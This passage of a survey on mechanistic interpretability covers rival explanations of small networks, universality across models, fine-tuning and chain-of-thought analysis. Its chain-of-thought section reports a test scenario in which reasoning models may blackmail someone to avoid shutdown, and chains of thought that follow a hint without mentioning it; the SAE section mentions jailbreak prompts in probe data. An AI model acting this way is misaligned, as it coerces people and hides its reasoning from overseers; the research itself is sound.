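It is hard to show that a list of a model's parts is complete. Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and a latent for deception can stay inactive on kinds of deception that have their own latents. Parts that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, so researchers would also have to check combinations.

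Compact proofs suggest assuming the worst about whatever an account leaves out. The account would be complete enough if the omitted parts could not cause harm in any combination. But worst-case assumptions about small errors already ruined some guarantees for a transformer with a single attention head. In a large model, an auditor would have to leave out very little or accept an estimate instead of a guarantee.

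### Is a complete account out of reach?

The argument that nobody will ever fully explain a large model rests on three premises:

1. Large models rely on a long tail of narrow heuristics and memorised facts, as well as on general algorithms.
2. No description much shorter than the weights can capture that tail.
3. A description of that length is too much for a person to grasp.

One piece of evidence for a long tail is that GPT-2 uses separate latents for narrow ranges of years when it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Training can replace a tail with a rule, as when the modular addition network dropped its memorised answers after learning the general algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues found that this depended on a penalty for large weights or some other form of regularisation. There also has to be a rule to learn. No rule gives the capital of every country, so a model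 that knows the capitals has to store them.

Stored facts plausibly have no short description, but they could still have a complete account. By ARC's standard, a long table fully explains facts that have no pattern. Noise is a harder problem, because researchers may have no short explanation of why thousands of small errors cancel. ARC treats these errors as random until somebody finds a pattern. This risks classifying something with a purpose as noise, which could easily have happened with the second wave in the network of Yip and colleagues.

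A simple calculation supports the claim about human limits. Suppose a ten-word sentence could explain each group of 1,000 weights. An account of GPT-2 small would then have 1.24 million words, which someone could read in about two working weeks. For a model with a trillion weights, the account would have ten billion words and take 76 years to read without a break. But length can't be the only obstacle, since the 432 weights that ARC failed to explain would fit on one page. That failure suggests that researchers lack the necessary methods, though they may still find them.

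People might also not need to grasp the whole account if computers could store and check it. Nobody reads the two million operations in one of the shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues. ARC accepts that people may not understand the whole account, and calls its own approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". The argument is strong against an account that one person could understand, but much weaker against one that machines can check. Someone would still have to tell the machine what to check. Gross and colleagues' method works for any property with a formal definition, such as accuracy at finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a definition for honesty.

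## Whether there is one right explanation

An explanation can pass every test in use and still have a rival that passes them too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, under given assumptions, the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to mechanistic interpretability. Explanations of a behaviour are identifiable if only one account of it can meet the standards that researchers have set. This can fail in three ways:

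- Several circuits in the same network may produce the behaviour.
- One circuit may support several algorithms, because people can interpret its activations differently.
- One algorithm may fit several sets of activations, so the tests don't show where the network carries it out.

Two explanations are rivals in this sense only if they answer the same question at the same level of detail. For example, "the model adds the numbers" and a list of the weights involved can both be true.

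### 45,000 accounts of one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was so small that they could run every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gates fitted the activations. They found 536 ways per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

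Another of their XOR networks has 24 readings, because describing its neurons as logic gates requires a researcher to decide which activations count as "true". One neuron, for example, is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when only one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "not both" if the middle value counts as true and "neither" if it doesn't. Some of the 24 readings differ only in how a neuron would respond to a combination of activations that no input produces.

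Stricter experiments could rule out some of these readings. For example, if the neuron means "not both", its high and middle activations are interchangeable, so swapping them should never change the answer. The team also set an easy test for the circuits themselves, checking their answers but not their completeness.

But interchange interventions, or swaps, don't leave a single explanation either. In a second search, the team started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when swapped. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different mappings onto the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

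The number of competing explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can enumerate circuits like this in a language model. Training on many tasks might leave fewer explanations there, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably expect anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

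### When the map does the work

For a variable spread over many neurons, interchange interventions need a map, which converts the activations into new coordinates before the swap and back again afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

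- Its possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- It solves the task.

The proof relies on each layer preserving the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables and give each one its own coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the coordinates back into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network works.

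The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something away was named first or second. With an invertible neural network as the map, the models matched the algorithm on every swap, even when their weights were random. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

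A powerful map still has to be learned, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one. Accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names that the map had not seen in training, so a map with perfect scores on familiar names may have memorised what to do with each name. On another task, the non-linear map stayed at about 50% for one of three algorithms, probably because it was too small.

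### What justifies a linear map?

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which can perform less of the computation themselves. This restriction needs a justification beyond giving sensible results. It is right if models represent every variable linearly, but the small recurrent networks that store sequences by size instead of direction are a counterexample. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak support for the restriction, since most searches have used linear maps. Neuroscientists also often use linear maps to relate brain activity to computational models, and critics have called these maps both too permissive and too restrictive.

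Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case. They compare the problem to the older debate about how powerful a probe should be. Researchers in that debate proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but did not agree on which to use.

Linear maps can also produce misleading explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) proved that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a model. One direction only has to separate the inputs into two groups, and moving the activations along the other has to change the output. If the groups are compact enough and far enough apart, swapping the combined coordinate changes the output as though the model used the grouping to determine it. This generalises the dormant pathways described above, because both directions can be active in normal use.

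The team showed this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. A map slightly more flexible than a rotation made Pythia-1B appear to follow the rule.

Their other example is an explanation that researchers could easily have believed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. If so, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation made this work, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates did. However, removing the plane of those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. The same method could also link the carry to changes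 in the answer other than ten. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing plane, so the removal test isn't conclusive, but together these results make the carry explanation hard to believe.

### Clock and pizza

Researchers have also disagreed over rival explanations of real trained networks. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and argues that some very similar networks use a different one.

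In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle to get their midpoint, as does the network studied by Yip and colleagues. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 + 7 and 5 + 11 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 4.

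The clock algorithm doesn't predict this weakness. Zhong and colleagues tested for it in two networks trained with modulus 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always attends equally to both numbers. They kept only one circle of each network's number vectors. The equal-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the equal-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The complete equal-attention network avoids most of these errors by combining several circles.

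In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons in each MLP by frequency, and examined the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected if the network adds the two vectors. With the clock algorithm, the points would all lie on the rim. The neurons in the clock network were also most active when the two numbers were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the pizza algorithm.

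This is good evidence against Zhong and colleagues' proposal that the clock network multiplies the two numbers in its attention layer. But the networks' outputs do differ. On a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends only on the distance between the two numbers, the equal-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. So the networks can share a representation but use it differently.

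*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm when described more abstractly, although their neurons differ in detail. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 2 and by 3 together identify any number from 0 to 5. Since 59 is prime, it has no such factors, but neurons can respond to approximate ones. In one pizza network, some neurons that are active for a number are also active for the numbers about four above and below it. Both kinds of network narrow down the answer by combining groups of neurons with different spacings.

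### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group operation, which combines any two elements of a set into a third and can always be undone by combining the result with another element. Following one rearrangement of five cards with another is also a group operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed a single explanation for how networks learn such operations. On this account, the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices using its neurons, and converts the product back into an element. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

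*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives a different account of networks trained on permutations, based on cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and combining each of its elements with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its other cosets are {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

The activations of a single neuron may not be enough to choose between these accounts. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π·2a/6) for a number a from 0 to 5. This value is an entry in a rotation matrix, which fits the first account. But it is 1 when a is 0 or 3 and −0.5 otherwise, so the neuron also perfectly detects the coset {0, 3}. To choose between the accounts, researchers have to find out how the network combines such neurons to get its answer.

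In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and co-authors concluded that two earlier accounts of these networks had left much of the networks' structure unexplained, and proposed one that combines them. They used it to derive compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. The proofs gave useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the explanation. These guarantees are stronger evidence than a list of matching activations, but they can't exclude a different account that gives equally good ones.

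### Stricter tests, several levels, or better predictions

One response is to demand more of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should cover all of a network's states, or give a causal reason for leaving some out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an account. *Evaluating Explanations* calls the right measure of simplicity an open question. In the cases above, stricter tests removed bad explanations. Testing on new names exposed the memorising maps, ablation cast doubt on the carry variable, and compact proofs showed which group networks didn't fit the proposed explanation. But no test has been shown to leave exactly one explanation, and the XOR results suggest that this is too much to expect.

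Others don't expect a single answer. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the search for a network's "true" features assumes that the network has one natural decomposition, whereas biologists and neuroscientists routinely describe mechanisms at several levels without treating the lowest as the most real. This pluralism suits modular addition, where networks can share an abstract algorithm but differ in their neurons. It doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues compared accounts with the same purpose and level of detail. Pluralists could accept conflicting accounts as useful, but those accounts can't all be right about which intermediate step a neuron computes. That matters if the field is defined by explanations that are falsifiable and "ontic" (describing what is really there), as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*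 (2025) proposes.

Judging explanations by their predictions avoids some of this argument if the rival explanations predict different things. The clock and pizza explanations, for example, predict different errors on opposite numbers. One type of prediction isn't enough, though. The carry variable explanation correctly predicted the result of a swap but wrongly implied that the model would add badly without that variable. If two explanations make the same predictions for every possible experiment, they may be the same explanation in different words.

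He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask instead which claims about a network a finite experiment can establish. For a given claim, they look for the network that is hardest to tell apart from the real one among all those for which the claim is false. If D is the average amount of information per trial that distinguishes the two, then a test that is certain to confirm a true claim eventually, and has at most a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

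log(1/α) / D

trials. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough. This happens, for example, when researchers observe only the inputs and outputs of two networks that compute the same function by different means. In one such pair, recording a single internal unit was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Claims of this kind can be true even when the full explanation isn't unique. For example, "Some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer" is true even if ten different pairs do. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models before testing them, and confirmed 220. The claims depend on a threshold for how often a swap must succeed. When the team raised it from 90% to 95%, some GPT-2-style models needed three heads instead of two. A confirmed claim also doesn't show which algorithm the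 heads carry out.

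## Whether findings carry over to other models, through training and across long outputs

Even a correct explanation describes only one trained network, and usually only how it handles short prompts. If another network does the same task differently, researchers have to start again. Olah and colleagues hoped in *Zoom In* that this would rarely happen. At best, the field could compile something like a periodic table of features, but at worst it would have to study a few important models and hope that they stop changing.

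The universality hypothesis has a weak form, that different models represent similar features, and a strong form, that they also use the same circuits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that circuits in different models can be alike in some respects and not in others. Their parts may do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at the same relative depth, or connect to the same kinds of parts.

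### The same model, trained again

The simplest test of whether findings carry over is to retrain a model with the same architecture and training text, changing only the random starting weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for 26 small GPT-style model designs, training each 5 or 50 times. They matched each attention head to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention scores were most similar, on a scale where 1 means identical.

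In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable. In deeper layers, unstable heads also tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer. The residual stream varied much less between runs, which fits the weak form of universality better than the strong one.

Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but the measure may explain part of this drop. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token would score 0.2 on five tokens and 0.02 on 50, because they agree only on the first token.

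Comparing features between models is also hard, because sparse dictionaries vary with the seed. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of latents had a close match in a second dictionary for the same model, so a 4% match between two different models would not be evidence that they represent different things. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for both models, but the standard version favours shared latents over those that belong to one model (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026), so it can make the models look more alike than they are.

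### One task in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested the strong form on the indirect-object task in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Xu selected heads by where they attend, using the groups known from GPT-2, and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

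| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Removing a different group of heads did the most harm in each model. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers even helped. Three further tasks gave similarly mixed results. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, although it almost always did so on the original study's very similar sentences. Until someone explains that gap, the exact numbers in the table should be read with caution.

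An earlier paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), found more consistency. The algorithm for the indirect-object task often stayed the same across model sizes and during training, even when different heads carried it out. Xu's models also differ in their training data and design, which may be why their results are less consistent. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports an intermediate result for modular arithmetic, where circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52% to 82% similar in structure.

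### Beyond ordinary transformers

Two models can share a feature by one measure and not by another. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999. A Fourier transform of these vectors has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they tested. These included transformers, older word vectors, and state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running state forward instead of using attention. But the same peaks appear when the transform is applied to counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

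The team then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on a modern recurrent network. They scored at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though it was trained on the same text and had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer.

For example, suppose a model represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The average sum rises from 4.5 for numbers ending in 0 to 13.5 for those ending in 9, which produces a pattern with period 10. But 4, 13 and 22 are all represented as 4, so no probe can recover their last digits. Finding the same peaks in two models is therefore weak evidence that they can do the same things with numbers.

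*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between Mamba and transformer circuits, whose similarity is 0.78 in activations but 0.23 in function. Mamba also has no attention patterns, so a search like Xu's would need a substitute for them.

Sparse autoencoders work on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens over several steps instead of generating them from left to right. But in *DLM-Scope* (2026), replacing early-layer activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes improved the model's predictions, whereas in ordinary language models it usually makes them worse. The rise in loss is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a reconstruction is in diffusion models, because a reconstruction that improves the predictions has also changed what the model does.

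Mixture-of-experts models may be easier to interpret than dense ones. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models than in comparable dense networks, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts language models are less polysemantic. The second paper proposes treating a whole expert as one unit, because the router sends it only related tokens.

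A proper test of universality would be to predict which kind of head matters most for a task in a model nobody has examined, and how much removing it will reduce performance. Xu comes close to this. On three of his four tasks, previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE, and he predicts the same for other mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral and DBRX. He bases this prediction on only one model and hasn't tested it. The best example of a confirmed prediction comes from modular addition. The theory in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* implied that deeper networks would need a number of features that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments confirmed this. But it is far easier to predict how networks do a task with one exact rule than how they handle ordinary language.

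### Induction heads and the timing of new abilities

Circuits may also change or appear during training. The classic example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a text contains "Michael Batkin" and later "Michael" again, and each name is one token. A head in an earlier layer stores at the position of "Batkin" the information that the previous token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Batkin" and raises the score of "Batkin" as the next token.

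In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form within a short period early in training. During the same period, models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. This suggested that a mechanism researchers understand could explain a visible jump in ability. But the timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, and researchers still debate how directly they contribute to in-context learning.

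The timing is at least regular for the simpler heads that attend to the previous token. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* compared nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. These heads appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied between runs. They formed slightly earlier and faster in larger models. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best of these heads attended to the previous token. However, the curve was fitted to models that had already been trained. To make a forecast, researchers would need to use it to predict when the heads form in a larger Pythia model before examining that model.

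### Measuring how tightly the data fix the weights

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms as a network trains, for example by following individual latents. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints, so that one latent can represent the same feature at each checkpoint. It found some latents that two checkpoints share and others that are specific to one.

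Singular learning theory instead measures how many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the current one. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Take a model with two weights, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If its loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. The good settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower λ means that the data leave more freedom in the weights.

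The theory also suggests why abilities might appear in stages. With n training examples, Bayesian inference favours solutions with a low value of

n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the average loss. A solution whose λ is higher by 10 has to lower the loss by 0.069 to win after 1,000 examples, but by only 0.00014 after a million. More complicated solutions can therefore take over as data accumulate. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this is a reason to look for stages rather than a proof that they occur. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses related measurements, found very similar large-scale structure in four small models trained from different seeds.

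Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared such measurements with a circuit they had found separately by intervention. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket in nested strings, using all 154 of its public checkpoints. They also found a flaw in the standard way of estimating λ, which samples weights near the trained ones. At this scale, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed the same.

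For each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, Ji and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises when its weights move and how much ablating it hurts performance. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so steepness is better for detecting that something is changing than for identifying which part is responsible. Steepness also changes at the same time as the ability. The correlations do not test whether steepness can predict a new ability, which would require it to change before the ability appears, in a model whose later checkpoints the researchers had not seen.

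### What fine-tuning changes

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions or reason at length. Fine-tuning may build new mechanisms or change when the model uses existing ones. If it mostly does the latter, explanations of the original model remain useful. According to *TuCo* (2025), Jain and co-authors found in synthetic tasks that fine-tuning adds a small "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that further training can easily remove this wrapper.

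For reasoning models, the answer seems to depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 latents stood for kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
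2. For each kind, they learned a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's most active latent determined which vector to add.

If the base model solves 50% of problems, the reasoning model 90% and this hybrid 80%, the hybrid recovers 75% of the gap. Hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and 11% for four trained to imitate another model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas imitation adds new ones.

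The first conclusion has better support than the second. A handful of vectors, added at 5% to 12% of tokens, can't contain many new abilities, although the hybrid relies on the reasoning model to choose when to add them. Low recovery could mean that the vectors were too crude to capture what imitation had changed. Recovery also rose from almost nothing in the two smallest imitation-trained models to 15–20% in the two largest. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also argue that later training adapts what the original model had learned.

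*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) shows that how much fine-tuning appears to change a model depends on the measurement. Fine-tuning on examples hardly changed the overall geometry of the activations, but it substantially changed which latents of a sparse autoencoder were active. The paper interprets this as a hidden change in meaning, though some of it could also come from latents near their thresholds, which a tiny shift can switch on or off. The autoencoder was trained before the fine-tuning, so it could not have learned latents for anything new.

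A stronger test would be to predict, from the base model alone, which mechanisms a planned round of fine-tuning will use, and then run the training. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) aims to make such predictions from the weights before supervised fine-tuning. Venhoff and colleagues' experiment can't do this because it needs the finished reasoning model for learning the vectors and for choosing when to apply them.

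### From one token to a chain of thought

Most of the methods covered so far, including attribution graphs, explain a single next token. Even for one token, the length of the preceding text matters. Anthropic found in September 2025 that the features active on an English text and its French translation overlap more in the last sentence of a paragraph than in the first. For unrelated texts, the overlap was lower in the last sentence than in the first, so the increase in translations probably reflects shared meaning that builds up over the paragraph. A study limited to single sentences would underestimate how many features the two languages share.

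Reasoning models write far more than a paragraph before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion weights. The average solution had 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences, so they used sentences as units. To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place, and calculated

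importance = D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)].

The divergence D_KL is 0 if the replacement leaves the distribution of final answers unchanged. If there are two possible answers and the replacement lowers the probability of one from 80% to 40%, D_KL is 0.38.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, which can miss the effect of a plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Suppose it then wrote "Let me check this by converting to decimal". If forced to answer at once, it might still say 20, whereas most full continuations might reach 19. Calculations therefore appeared most important under forced answering, while sentences that make a plan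 or express doubt appeared most important under resampling.

The team also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. This is partly because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that neither method measures how strongly one sentence affected the particular later sentence the model actually wrote, and proposes a method that does.

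Models often repeat an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed away and counted the attempts. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model may blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Someone who read only the transcript could easily have named self-preservation as the motive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, that is like the probability of one falling from 50% to about 47%. Removing plans had a larger effect.

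Replacing sentences in a chain of thought with handwritten ones gave weaker and less reliable results than replacing them with sentences the model produced itself. The model often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit its earlier reasoning. Handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning steps look less important than they are.

### Resampling is not patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which internal states lead to the next token in a fixed text. Resampling keeps the text only up to a certain point and measures how the possible continuations change. It covers thousands of tokens and the randomness in choosing them, but it can identify a sentence as decisive without showing which heads produced it. Patching can show that a head is essential for one token, but that head may have no effect on the final answer because the model would have reached it another way.

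Macar and colleagues combined the two ideas in an experiment with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. As they moved more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual, indicating that the hint had biased many small steps.

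This resembles patching, but it transfers only the words. The model recomputes its activations without the hint, so any information in the original activations that isn't in the words is lost. To find out whether such information matters, researchers would have to patch the original activations as well. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for attention heads that carry out a strategy over several written steps of a deduction. Its model follows worked examples in the prompt, which makes the steps much more regular than in free reasoning.

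Bogdan and colleagues also applied their methods to other reasoning models, and sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models in the blackmail scenario. Researchers found these regularities by running the experiments, not by forecasting them. To make a forecast for a fifth model, they would need to identify from a single transcript, before any resampling, which sentences would change the model's decision if replaced, and by how much.

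## Whether practical use should be the test

Researchers who disagree about what makes an explanation correct might still agree on whether it is useful. To pass a test of practical use, an interpretability method has to help with a task that people outside the field care about, such as catching harmful requests or finding out why a model misbehaved. It also has to beat simpler methods, such as questioning the model or reading its written reasoning. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues for this test because most studies judge sparse autoencoders by scores such as reconstruction error, which don't measure practical use.

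The main objection to this test is that basic science often has no use at first. A network that adds modulo 113 had no practical use, but explaining one gave researchers an example for checking later ideas. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when a field tries to reward both understanding and measurable results, the results crowd out the understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail at both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the statement may be invented.

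This objection is strong against requiring every new project to pass the test, but weaker against applying the test to a method that researchers have worked on for years, as they had with SAEs by 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes using SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter, while an ordinary probe can use any coincidence in its training data.

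The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included four jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. To test how well the probes generalised, the team used another 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless request.

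The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions instead of the activations, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

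SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which distinguished the two groups because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such clues before comparing the methods, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from one task. In hindsight, they doubt that even a perfect SAE would necessarily have beaten the baseline, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They were more troubled that, after so much work, researchers had found so few convincing cases of SAEs beating a good baseline. They therefore made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

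Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They chose four conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Ordinary probes did better on average in all four. Because a method that rarely wins can still be useful if its user can tell when to choose it, the team also compared a toolbox containing both kinds of probe with one containing only ordinary methods. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them didn't consistently improve the toolbox. Simple methods, such as looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe, could also find misleading clues in the data.

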